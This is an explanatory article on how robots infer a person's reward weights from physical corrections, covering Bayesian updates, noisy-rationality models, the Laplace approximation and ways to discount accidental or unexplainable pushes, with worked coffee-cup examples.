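# Noise and dependence in sequences of physical corrections to robots

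## How does a push become evidence about what a person wants?

Learning from physical corrections is a branch of robotics in which a person teaches a robot by pushing it while it works. If someone sees that the robot's planned path is wrong, or just doesn't like it, they can push, pull or twist the arm, which is called a correction. The software tries to infer from the force what the person cares about, and changes the rest of the motion to match. The approach belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer the goal behind observed behaviour. Most of those methods learn from complete demonstrations after they have finished. A correction provides much less information, perhaps a second of force on one part of the arm, and the software has to learn from it before the task ends.

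The idea that a push carries information about the task is fairly recent. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, contrast it with the usual practice of treating physical contact as a disturbance. In their motivating example, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee from a cabinet down to a table. If the arm carries the mug so high that a slip would break it, or passes over the owner's laptop, the owner can push the arm.

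### Features, weights and the robot's plan

To learn from the push, the software needs a set of features, which are measurable aspects of the motion that the owner might care about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) defines three that fit the coffee task. Efficiency is the squared velocity of the arm, summed over the path. The table feature is the distance between the cup and the table, summed the same way. The laptop feature is zero while the cup is outside a sphere of radius L around the laptop, and inside the sphere it grows as L minus the cup's distance from the laptop. The total of a feature along a trajectory ξ is its feature count, and Φ(ξ) is the list of all the counts.

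How much the person values each feature is a matter of reward weights, written θ. The reward of a whole trajectory is the weighted sum

R(ξ; θ) = θ·Φ(ξ) = θ_efficiency Φ_efficiency + θ_table Φ_table + θ_laptop Φ_laptop.

All three features measure something unwelcome, so the weights are negative for an owner who wants the cup low and clear of the laptop. A weight of zero means the owner is indifferent to that feature. (Bobu and colleagues use a cost that the robot minimises, which is equivalent with the sign reversed.) The linear form is restrictive because it makes ten centimetres of excess height at one moment exactly as bad as one centimetre at each of ten moments, and some owners would disagree.

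The robot does not know θ. It holds an estimate, θ̂, and plans the trajectory that is best under that estimate:

ξ_r = the trajectory ξ that maximises θ̂·Φ(ξ).

In simulations of a coffee-carrying robot in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the initial estimate θ̂ gave weight only to path length, so the robot moved in a straight line from start to goal. If the planner works correctly and the path is still wrong, the error is in θ̂ or in the list of features. These methods take the designer's list as given and attribute the error to θ̂.

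### From disturbance to observation

The older way to respond to a push is impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring and damper centred on the planned path. The arm yields when the owner presses it and returns when the owner lets go. This is safe and comfortable, and learning robots still use it to track their plans. But impedance control alone never changes the plan, so an owner who wants the mug lower has to hold the arm down until the mug reaches the table.

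Bajcsy and colleagues reason that people mostly push on purpose, because something is wrong, and that the push is therefore an observation of θ. They treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for acting when part of the situation is hidden. The state consists of the arm's position and velocity, which the sensors measure, and θ, which stays constant during the task and which only the owner knows. The robot cannot measure θ directly, but the forces that the owner applies depend on it.

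Pushes are unusual observations, though, because they also move the arm and take effort from the owner. Losey and colleagues subtract a penalty for that effort from the reward, and they let the planner use a push only as information, because a planner that relied on future pushes might leave part of the work to the owner.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested learning from pushes on a real seven-jointed arm. Ten people corrected the arm when it tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop, both with learning and with impedance control. With learning, people applied significantly less force and for less time, and the robot came closer to the desired motion. Their average rating of how well the robot understood them was 5.10 out of 7 with learning and 1.70 without. Ratings of predictability hardly differed (4.70 with learning, 4.90 without), and one participant remarked that a hard enough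 push seemed to make the robot "fall into another mode".

The conditions of the comparison favoured learning. The researchers chose the objective, showed participants the desired path beforehand, and left the robot only one weight to learn in each task. The participants all had technical backgrounds and knew they were there to correct the robot. The study therefore supports learning from deliberate pushes over ignoring them when nearly everything else is already known. It does not test how the robot handles unintended contact.

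### From one push to a whole path

A push happens at one moment, while feature counts belong to whole trajectories. In principle the software could connect the two directly, by working out for every candidate θ how much reward would follow from this exact force if the robot behaved perfectly ever after. That is too slow for a moving arm. Losey and colleagues instead put an intermediate step between force and weights, the intended trajectory, which is the whole path that the robot takes the push to be asking for:

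ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h.

Here ξ_r is the current plan. U_h is a list with one entry for each moment of the path. The entry for the moment of the push is the owner's force, and all the others are zero. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads that force over the neighbouring moments, and the number μ sets how far a given force bends the path.

Suppose, for example, that the plan has seven waypoints and lowers the cup in a straight line from 60 centimetres above the table to the table top. Halfway, the owner presses down with 4 newtons. Let μ be 2 centimetres per newton, and let A be the simplest matrix that links each waypoint to its two neighbours (twos on the diagonal, minus ones beside it). The middle column of A⁻¹ is then 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1, 0.5, and the path changes as follows.

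| Waypoint | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (push) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned height (cm) | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Change (cm) | 0 | −4 | −8 | −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 |
| Intended height (cm) | 60 | 46 | 32 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

The end-points stay fixed and the change tapers off on both sides of the push, like a string pulled down in the middle. The change also moves waypoints that the cup has already passed. This does no harm because the arm doesn't have to follow the new path. The software only compares the path's feature counts with those of the plan. If A had been the identity matrix, only the middle waypoint would have dropped, leaving a sudden dip that no owner would want.

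A can be chosen in different ways. Bajcsy and colleagues used a matrix based on acceleration, and Losey and colleagues used one based on velocity, as in the table. Both took the mathematics from *Movement Primitives via Optimization* (Dragan, Muelling and colleagues, 2015), which studies how robots can adapt a demonstrated motion to a new situation. That study also found that the choice matters, because a norm suited to the task can significantly improve how accurately a robot generalises a demonstration.

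*Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017) introduced the practice of bending a robot's future path in response to a force. The method assumes that the present force will continue over the coming stretch, and it chooses the smoothest deformation that rejoins the old plan at the end of that stretch. Ten people tried this on a wrist exoskeleton, steering a cursor round obstacles. Adding the deformations to impedance control cut their average torque from 4.64 to 2.25 newton-metres, and the share of time in which they pressed noticeably from 58 to 21 per cent. Collisions and tracking error did not differ significantly. People evidently find such deformations helpful, but the experiment did not test whether the deformed path was the one they had in mind.

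That gap matters once the robot treats the path as evidence, because part of what it learns from a push then comes from its designer's choice of A and μ. A 4-newton press halfway down reveals little about what the owner wants at waypoint 5, since the 4-centimetre change there comes from A. Doubling μ would double every change in the table, and the robot would take the same press as a request for a much lower path.

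To learn from a push, a robot must do more than deform its path. In one of Losey and colleagues' simulations, a robot took its deformed path as the new plan but left its weights θ̂ unchanged, and it had to be pushed clear of the laptop bit by bit. A second robot used the same deformations to update its weights, and after four corrections it kept clear of the laptop unaided. Learned weights also apply in places where nobody has pushed the robot, so a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will stay close to the next.

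### Updating on one push

The step from intended trajectory to weights uses Bayes' rule:

P(θ | push) = P(push | θ) × P(θ) / [the same product, summed over all candidate θ].

P(θ) is the probability the robot assigns to the weights θ before the push. P(push | θ) is the observation model, the probability that a person with those weights would push in this way. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability the robot assigns to θ after accounting for the push.

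Suppose that the robot considers only two owners. One cares about a short, even path and nothing else, with weights (−1, 0, 0) for efficiency, table and laptop. The other also wants the cup low, with weights (−1, −0.5, 0). Before the push the robot gives the second owner a probability of 0.1, the starting value that Losey and colleagues used in a simulation with two candidates. With heights in units of 10 centimetres and one time step between waypoints, the press raises the efficiency count from 6 to 6.96, because the cup now descends unevenly, and lowers the table count from 21 to 17.4. (Sideways motion is the same on both paths and drops out.)

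| | Short path only | Short and low |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the planned path | −6.00 | −16.50 |
| Reward of the intended path | −6.96 | −15.66 |
| Probability before the push | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of such a push | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Product of the two probabilities | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Probability after the push | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Rewards are comparable only within a column. The first owner would lose 0.96 by asking for the lower path, and the second would gain 0.84, so the second owner is more likely to give a push like this. The values 0.1 and 0.6 are illustrative, but their ratio is close to what the usual observation model gives for these rewards. In that model, the probability that a person chooses an option rises exponentially with its reward. Only the ratio matters, because multiplying both values by the same number leaves the posterior unchanged.

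One press has raised the probability of "short and low" from 10 to 40 per cent. The robot's next move depends on how it uses the posterior. If it plans for the single most probable owner, it keeps its straight line, because "short path only" is still more probable, at 60 per cent. If it plans for the average of the two sets of weights, the table weight becomes −0.2 and the best path dips to 25.5 centimetres in the middle.

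The disturbance view fits into the same rule. A robot that treats pushes as random assigns them the same probability under every θ. If that probability is 0.3 in both columns, the products are 0.27 and 0.03, which normalize to the original 0.9 and 0.1, so the robot learns nothing however often the owner pushes. It can learn only when the observation model assigns a push different probabilities under different θ, and if those differences are wrong, the update will be wrong too.

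### Where the evidence misleads

People push imprecisely. An arm with seven joints is awkward to steer by hand, so someone who means only to lower the cup may also tilt it or drag it sideways. If the press in the example also took the cup 5 centimetres inside the sphere around the laptop, the laptop count would rise. Candidates that penalise closeness to the laptop would then explain the push less well and lose probability, even though the owner wasn't thinking about the laptop. Losey and colleagues simulated a person like this, who wanted the cup nearer the table but also kept pulling it towards their own body.

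Some contact is not a correction. The owner may brush the arm while reaching for a pen, or the arm may hit something unexpected, and the force sensors register either event much as they would a deliberate push. Losey and O'Malley recommend filtering the measured force before acting on it, for instance by ignoring forces below a threshold. Even a deliberate push may be about something the robot cannot represent. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who presses a cup towards the table when the robot has no feature for the table, so anything the robot infers from the press will be about something else.

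Finally, a push may make sense only together with others. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of the table. The person can handle only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm away from the wet patch moves it closer to the second and squeezes the bag, and a push on the second arm then restores the bag's shape. Taken alone, the first push is evidence that the person does not mind crushed groceries. With the coffee, an owner might lift the cup to clear the laptop and press it down again on the far side, and a robot that saw only the lift would conclude that the owner likes the cup high. The derivations of both Bajcsy and colleagues and Losey and colleagues assume that pushes are conditionally independent given the weights and the current plan, so each push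 counts as separate evidence.

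## How is an imprecise push modelled?

Because pushes are imprecise, an observation model has to give some probability to pushes that serve the person's wishes badly. Four kinds of model are in common use. Three of them place the error in the choice of push, the choice of path or the feature counts. The fourth allows any error as long as the push makes the plan better.

### Choosing among pushes or among paths

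The usual exponential model treats people as noisily rational, which means that they favour better options but do not always choose the best one. Losey and colleagues start from a version in which the options are the pushes themselves:

P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) = exp Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ) / ∫ exp Q(x, u_r + ũ; θ) dũ.

Here x is the state of the arm, u_r is the robot's own action and u_h is the owner's push. Q is the total reward that follows from the push if the robot behaves perfectly afterwards. The integral over every push ũ that the owner could have made is the normaliser, which turns the scores into probabilities.

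Under this formula, the frequency of a mistake depends only on how bad its consequences are, so an owner will often push a little too hard when that hardly matters and will rarely do something that ruins the task. Real slips probably don't follow this rule very closely, since a hand may slip as easily beside a laptop as beside an empty stretch of table.

For speed, Losey and colleagues move the choice from pushes to intended trajectories:

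P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) = exp(R(ξ_h; θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²) / ∫ exp(R(ξ̃; θ) − λ‖ξ̃ − ξ_r‖²) dξ̃.

The owner now picks a whole path ξ_h, and an error means picking a path that is not the best. The λ term represents effort, since a path further from the plan ξ_r takes more pushing. This term makes modest improvements more probable.

Both formulas depend on what else the owner could have done. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines the options for a correction as all possible changes from the current trajectory to another. That set is convenient, but it includes many changes that nobody could ask for with one push on one part of a robot arm.

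### What replaces the normaliser

The numerator of the path formula is easy to compute, but the normaliser is hard because it integrates the scores of all possible paths. For a seven-jointed arm and a path with 100 waypoints, the integral runs over 700 coordinates. The robot cannot leave the normaliser out, because its value changes with θ. If θ describes an owner who dislikes the current plan, many alternative paths score well, which makes the normaliser larger and any particular correction less probable.

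Losey and colleagues use Laplace's method, which replaces the exponent with a quadratic function around a chosen point, so that the integral becomes a Gaussian one with a known answer. They expand around the current plan and arrive at

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ≈ exp(R(ξ_h; θ) − R(ξ_r; θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²).

In effect, the reward of the plan stands in for the whole integral. To estimate θ after one push, they take the logarithm and add a Gaussian prior centred on the current estimate θ̂, with variance α. The robot then looks for the θ that maximises

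θ·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖² − ‖θ − θ̂‖² / 2α.

The middle term does not contain θ. It lowers the score of every candidate by the same amount, so it has no influence on which one comes out best, and the robot never needs to know λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

new θ̂ = θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)).

When a push raises or lowers a feature count, the weight of that feature moves in the same direction. The rule takes almost no computing, so an arm can use it while moving.

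The approximation is accurate for weights under which the robot's plan is already the best path. For other weights, the reward has a nonzero gradient at ξ_r, which enlarges the true integral by a factor that the approximation omits. People correct a robot because its plan is not the best one for them, so the approximation is least accurate for the candidate weights that matter most. The approximation is also the reason λ drops out, since λ and θ both appear inside the integral in the exact normaliser. Finally, the approximate log-likelihood is linear in θ, so without the prior there would be no maximum and the estimated weights could grow without limit.

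### Asking only for an improvement

Coactive learning assumes much less about the owner. The owner may push too gently or in an odd direction, as long as the corrected path has a higher reward than the plan, R(ξ_h; θ) > R(ξ_r; θ). Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, describe the standard algorithm, the Preference Perceptron of Shivaswamy and Joachims. It shifts the weights to raise the estimated reward of the corrected path relative to the plan. Losey and colleagues derived the same update rule from noisily rational choice. Because two quite different assumptions about people lead to the same rule, a robot's success with it is not evidence for either assumption.

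A softer version allows that the push may sometimes make things worse. Mehta and Losey (2024), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, give the probability that one path beats another as

P(ξ_h better than ξ_r | θ) = exp R(ξ_h; θ) / (exp R(ξ_h; θ) + exp R(ξ_r; θ)).

With only two options, the normaliser is a sum of two terms. Mehta and Losey also compare the correction with nearby variations of itself, made by adding smooth random bends to the stretch of path that the person changed. This comparison makes the strong assumption that the person showed the right way to do that part of the task.

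They trained neural networks on these comparisons and tested them on a real six-jointed arm with simulated people. When the robot knew all the relevant features, their method did no better than coactive learning, and it did worse on a cup-carrying task. Their method ended with less regret (the reward lost relative to the ideal path) on two of the three tasks when the robot lacked one feature, and on all three when it lacked every feature. However, the simulated people gave optimal input, so these trials tested the method with missing features but not with imprecise pushes.

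Comparisons have since worked on real corrections. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people and treated each corrected path as preferable to the planned continuation, without assuming it was optimal. A parameter σ sets how noisy these preferences are. Value functions trained this way were particularly effective at inferring the person's intended goal.

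### Missing a target

Losey and O'Malley's own proposal puts the error in the feature counts:

Φ(ξ_h) = Φ(ξ*(θ)) + n.

Here ξ*(θ) is the best possible path for an owner with weights θ, and n is Gaussian error with mean zero. The owner aims for this path and overshoots as often as they undershoot. The Gaussian form suits a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity, and its normaliser does not depend on θ.

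However, the model treats the size of a push as a measure of how strong the person's preference is. If someone is content to nudge the cup part of the way down, the model infers a weak preference for a low cup. In coactive learning, the same nudge would count only as an improvement. Losey and O'Malley acknowledge that real errors may be biased, in which case their mean is not zero.

### One clumsy press

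Suppose the coffee owner again presses the arm down with 4 newtons halfway through the descent, but this time also drags the cup 6 centimetres sideways. The sideways change tapers off along the path just as the vertical one does. The lowered path would have cleared the sphere around the laptop by 1 centimetre, but the drag moves the cup 5 centimetres into the sphere at the middle waypoint.

In units of 10 centimetres, the press raises the efficiency count by 1.20 (0.96 from the uneven descent and 0.24 from the detour), lowers the table count by 3.60 and raises the laptop count by 0.50. The robot considers three possible owners and gives each a probability of one third. Their weights for efficiency, table and laptop are (−1, 0, 0), (−1, −0.5, 0) and (−1, −0.5, −2). The real owner is the third, who wants the cup low and clear of the laptop.

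| | Short path only | Short and low | Short, low and clear of laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward from plan to corrected path | −1.20 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| Posterior: choice among paths, with Laplace | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Posterior: comparison with the plan | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Posterior: comparison with the plan and with the same press minus the drag | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

Every model favours the wrong owner, because each treats the drag as part of what the person meant. For the choice among paths, the likelihoods are proportional to exp(−1.20), exp(0.60) and exp(−0.40), or 0.30, 1.82 and 0.67. The comparison gives 0.23, 0.65 and 0.40. It favours the wrong owner less strongly because its probabilities cannot exceed one, so a huge improvement counts for little more than a clear one.

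Adding the nearby variation counts further against the real owner, who would have much preferred the press without the drag. The extra comparison would have been useful if the owner had meant the whole movement, but here it only penalises the slip. Strict coactive learning, which makes no allowance for noise, does worst. The press with the drag made the path slightly worse for the real owner, so the strict method rules that owner out and leaves "short and low" as the only candidate.

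The update rule has the same problem. With α = 0.1, a starting estimate of (−1, 0, 0) and the efficiency weight held fixed, the update moves the table weight to −0.36, most of the way to the correct −0.5. It also moves the laptop weight to +0.05, which gives the robot a slight preference for carrying coffee close to the laptop.

The Laplace approximation can make a robot too confident after a single push. In the example, the reward for the two owners who don't care about the laptop is quadratic in the waypoint positions, so the normaliser has an exact formula. Under the approximation, the press is 6.0 times as probable from the "short and low" owner as from the "short path only" owner. With the exact normaliser, the ratio is 4.8 if λ is 1, and it falls towards 2.0 as λ approaches zero. The size of the error therefore depends on the effort term, which the approximation removes.

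### How reliable is the person?

Noisily rational models usually multiply the reward by a rationality coefficient β, so that the probability of an option is proportional to exp(βR). A person with a β of zero pushes at random, and one with a very large β almost never errs. The formulas above omit β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. For the clumsy press and the choice among paths, β changes the posterior as follows.

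| β | Short path only | Short and low | Short, low and clear of laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 3 | less than 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The more reliable the robot assumes its owner to be, the more a mistaken push misleads it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove a general form of this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. When a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. When a person always chooses the best option, the true reward has the highest likelihood at any β, possibly tied with others. Underestimating β therefore does less harm than overestimating it, and Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side. But a robot with β near zero learns almost nothing, so its owner has to keep pushing.

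β does not appear separately in the update rule. Multiplying the reward by β turns the learning rate α into αβ, so a designer who picks a learning rate is also judging how reliable people are. Pushes alone cannot separate β from the size of the weights, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β. In the example, the efficiency weight of −1 fixes the scale.

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether estimating β improves inference. In simulated grid worlds, they gave simulated people a known reward, recorded their choices and found the β that fitted best. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted value led to much better inference than the default of 1, and it came close to the results with the true β. In a study with seven people, fitting β also helped with demonstrations, which slippery controls had made difficult, but it made little difference to comparisons,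 which people answered almost perfectly. Pushing an arm with many joints seems closer to the difficult demonstrations, but nobody in this study pushed a robot. The procedure also relies on people being able to act on a reward they have been given.

### When the person errs in some other way

A well-chosen β can partly account for systematic errors as well as random ones. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, it improved inference from people who were short-sighted or who attended only to the most intense moments, but not from people who were too optimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, inference was often much worse than that of a robot that knew the exact bias.

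*Human Irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) suggests that this gap matters. It simulated people with various biases and compared a robot that knew the bias with one that always assumed noisy rationality, with β at 10. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the choice of bias did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk towards a small reward because they cannot see the big loss behind it, and a robot that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the loss doesn't bother them.

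*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of the person can lead to a large error in the inferred weights. For any task with continuous actions and any set of observations, it is possible to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true weights are far from the inferred ones. Pushes are continuous actions, so the result covers them in principle. However, the construction is very artificial, because it alters the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that the robot observed.

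Hong and colleagues prove that if the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the weights change, with a curvature of at least c, then the expected squared error in the weights is at most 2/c times the average divergence between real and assumed behaviour. They found the predicted pattern in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. When they moved the model step by step towards a policy learned from ten people's play, the error in the inferred reward shrank. The bound doesn't conflict with the findings of Chan and colleagues, because it allows large errors when the model is far off, and a β of 10 describes a very reliable person. The guarantee does not extend to the Laplace approximation, because its log-likelihood is a straight line and c would be zero.

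### Errors that average out and errors that do not

A random error differs from push to push and has no preferred direction. If an owner's sideways slips have a standard deviation of 6 centimetres, the average of nine independent slips has one of 2 centimetres, and more pushes reduce it further. A systematic error does not shrink. An owner who always pulls the cup 5 centimetres towards their own body will still be off by 5 centimetres on average after nine hundred pushes. β describes only how much people scatter, so no value of it can tell the robot which way they lean. (What such a lasting error does to a whole sequence of updates is a separate problem.)

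Random slips of the hand can also cause systematic errors in the feature counts. If the clumsy owner drags the cup 6 centimetres towards the laptop half the time and 6 centimetres away from it the other half, the average drag is zero. But the drags towards the laptop add 0.50 to the laptop count and the drags away add nothing, so the average error in the count is 0.25. The efficiency count rises by 0.24 in both directions, because any detour lengthens the path. Assuming that errors in the feature counts are Gaussian with mean zero is therefore a stronger assumption than assuming that the hand's errors average to zero.

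Losey and colleagues measured the effect of a lean by simulating a person who kept pulling the cup towards their own body and also made random errors. With the full update rule, the robot first learned that closeness to the person mattered, and the person then had to undo this. The person corrected the robot during 5.24 timesteps on average, compared with 3.56 when the robot updated only the feature that had changed most. In the coffee example, this restriction would change only the table weight and leave the laptop weight at zero.

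Direct measurements of how people err when they guide arms with many joints seem scarce. The closest may be another experiment by Losey and colleagues, in which twelve people corrected the height and tilt of a cup on a seven-jointed arm. The researchers had set the true weights themselves, so they could count how often a push moved a weight in the wrong direction. This happened significantly less often, for both tilt and height, when the robot updated one feature at a time. However, when only the height needed correcting, this restriction left the robot with a less accurate height. The counts show that unintended changes happen with real people, but they combine people's errors with those of the robot's deformed path and its update rule. Separating the two would require recording the force a person applies and comparing it with the force they meant to apply.

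*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) offers indirect evidence that people's corrections show where to adjust a robot arm better than they show by how much. The study compared two ways of using corrections to a seven-jointed arm. The first predicted the corrections and applied them, and it succeeded in 3, 5 and 3 of 12 trials with a tray, a marker and a cup. The second used the corrections only to find the set of directions in which to adjust the arm, and learned the adjustments themselves from success at the task. It succeeded in 12, 7 and 8 trials. Even when restricted to the same directions, the first method made larger adjustments than the second. However, the software that predicted the corrections may be responsible for part of the first method's failure.

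A push can be ambiguous even when the hand is perfectly steady. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. They placed a harmless cup next to a laptop and moved the robot away from the laptop themselves, varying the number of examples. All of their models learned to avoid the area around both objects, rather than the laptop alone. When the researchers kept the robot's path fixed and moved the laptop instead, one of the models learned something close to the right feature.

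## How can a robot discount a push that was accidental or that it cannot explain?

The models of imprecise pushes all assume that the owner meant to push. Suppose the owner reaches for a pen and their elbow presses the cup down with 2 newtons. The update rule treats this as a deliberate push half as strong as the earlier 4-newton press and moves the table weight from 0 to −0.18. A robot that treats every contact as a disturbance avoids this mistake but also learns nothing from deliberate pushes.

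### Mixing the two extremes

A mixture model combines these two robots by allowing each push to be either an accident or a correction:

P(push | θ) = ε × p_accident(push) + (1 − ε) × p_meant(push | θ).

Here ε is the share of contacts that are accidents, and p_accident does not depend on θ. As an invented example, suppose 10 per cent of contacts are accidents and an accident produces this particular push with a density of 0.05 per newton, as it would if accidental forces were spread evenly from −10 to 10 newtons. An owner who wants the cup low would give the push with a density of 0.002, and one who doesn't care about height with a density of 0.0002.

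| Model | Wants the cup low | Doesn't care | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every push is meant | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 10 |
| Every push is an accident | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Mixture | 0.0068 | 0.0052 | 1.3 |

The mixture shrinks the evidence from 10:1 to about 1.3:1. If the two owners were equally probable beforehand, the probability of the one who wants the cup low rises to 57 per cent instead of 91. The probability that the push was an accident is 83 per cent.

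If the push were one that people often give on purpose, with both densities a hundred times higher, at 0.2 and 0.02, the ratio would be 8.0 and the probability of an accident only 5 per cent. With the accident term, the robot needs the actual densities and not just their ratio, so an error in the normaliser can make it give a push too much or too little weight.

The accident term also limits how much any one push can mislead the robot. The likelihood of this push is at least 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 under every candidate, so the push cannot rule any of them out. Strict coactive learning has no such minimum, which is why the clumsy press eliminated the real owner.

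### Sorting contacts by force

In the example, every contact has a 10 per cent probability of being an accident, but the force signal may help the robot adjust that figure. A bump is often short and sharp, while someone who wants to move the robot's arm tends to keep pressing. If the signal lowered the probability of an accident to 1 per cent before the robot considered any θ, the same push would favour the low cup by 3.6 to 1.

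*The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024), a review, describes earlier work that combined force readings at the robot's hand with motor currents to tell accidental collisions from intentional contacts. The robot could then halt after a collision and yield to a deliberate push. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) includes this classification among the steps of handling a contact, although its own classifier separates people from objects. Working robots often skip this step and simply stop, so nobody could teach them by pushing. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports that collaborative robots in practice stop as soon as they detect a collision, without further analysis.

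Some recent systems that learn from pushes test for contact, which is easier than testing for intent. Both *TATIC* (2026) and *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) compare measured joint torques with those a model of the arm predicts, and treat a large difference as contact. In *TATIC*, a smoothed version of the difference must stay above a threshold for several consecutive samples. This filters out sensor glitches and very brief knocks, but it would let through an accidental lean on the arm.

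*MOMO* (2026), a system for adapting robot skills by touch, speech and a graphical interface, comes closer to a test of intent. It ignores estimated forces below 7 newtons. For each direction of motion, it also keeps an "energy tank", a running total that drains over time, and treats the contact as intended when the total passes a trigger level. For position corrections, the robot changes its path only along the axes where it has detected intent, so a weak sideways slip during a firm downward press might do no harm. But this filter would miss the 4-newton press in the coffee example, and the robot's collision stop has to be switched off while the detection is running.

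Recent figures for how often a detector mistakes a bump for a correction are hard to find. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), another review, lists separating human intent from environmental disturbances as a practical difficulty of force sensing. While error rates remain unknown, including a detector's output in the mixture as a probability seems safer than using it to accept or reject pushes outright.

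### Asking whether any reward explains the push

Even a perfect detector of intent would not help when the owner deliberately corrects something that the robot has no feature for. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot's arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance to people, but the push also brings the arm nearer to the table, so the robot learns to stay low. The paper proposes that the robot check whether any reward it can represent explains the push, and learn less if none does.

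Bobu and colleagues use the rationality coefficient β as their measure. Ideally, the robot would hold joint probabilities over θ and β. If a push looks like a bad choice under every θ, most of the probability moves to low values of β, where the robot learns little from the push. This calculation is too slow for a moving arm, so they break it into steps.

The robot first bends its path in response to the push u_h, as before, and computes the new feature counts. Then it searches for u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same counts. An owner who wanted only that change could have saved effort by using u*, so any extra force suggests that they wanted something else. The estimate of β is

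β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of components in the push and λ is the weight of effort. Because people tend to change several features by accident, the robot makes a separate estimate for each feature.

For the table feature in the coffee example, u* is the downward part of the push. With three force components and λ = 1, three different pushes give the following estimates.

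| Push | ‖u_h‖² | ‖u*‖² | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 N down, 0.5 N sideways | 16.25 | 16 | 6.0 |
| 4 N down, 2 N sideways (the clumsy press) | 20 | 16 | 0.38 |
| 1 N down, 4 N sideways (away from the owner's body) | 17 | 1 | 0.09 |

Next, the robot converts β̂ into P(E = 1 | β̂), the probability that its features explain the push. The researchers recorded pushes whose purpose they knew, then fitted one curve to the β̂ values from explained pushes and another to those from unexplained pushes. The robot calculates the probability from these two curves using Bayes' rule with even prior odds.

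Finally, the robot applies the usual update multiplied by a factor w between 0 and 1:

new θ̂ = θ̂ + αw(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)), with w = Γ₁ / (Γ₁ + Γ₀).

With ΔΦ for the change in one feature count, and with signs adapted to rewards, the two terms are

Γ₁ = P(E = 1 | β̂) exp(θ̂ΔΦ) and Γ₀ = P(E = 0 | β̂) √(ν/π) exp(−νΔΦ²).

This is again a mixture. Γ₁ describes an owner who cares about the feature, and Γ₀ describes random changes around the current plan. ν sets how narrowly those changes cluster. Γ₁ contains the new estimate, θ̂, so the robot has to solve the equation numerically.

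Suppose the β̂ of 0.09 for the push away from the body translates into a 10 per cent chance that the table feature explains that push. The push lowers the table count by 0.9, so with α = 0.1 the ordinary rule would move the table weight from 0 to −0.09. If ν is 1, w is 0.31, so the weight moves only to −0.03.

A poor choice of ν can undo this protection. If the owner gives the same push three times as hard, β̂ falls to 0.01 and the table count drops by 2.7, which is extremely improbable under a Gaussian with ν = 1. Even with only a 1 per cent chance that the feature explains the push, w rises to 0.98 and the robot learns almost fully from a push it should discount. With ν = 0.1, w would be 0.11. Bobu and colleagues (2020) note that a ν close to zero or a very large ν brings back the ordinary update. They recommend using recorded pushes to set ν, but cannot yet do this automatically.

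### What the user data support

The recorded pushes came from twelve people, who each corrected a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. Bobu and colleagues asked them to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body or its tilt, and to intervene only once per run. The robot did not learn during these runs. Afterwards, the researchers computed β̂ for robots with different sets of features, so that the same push could be explained by one robot's features but not by another's.

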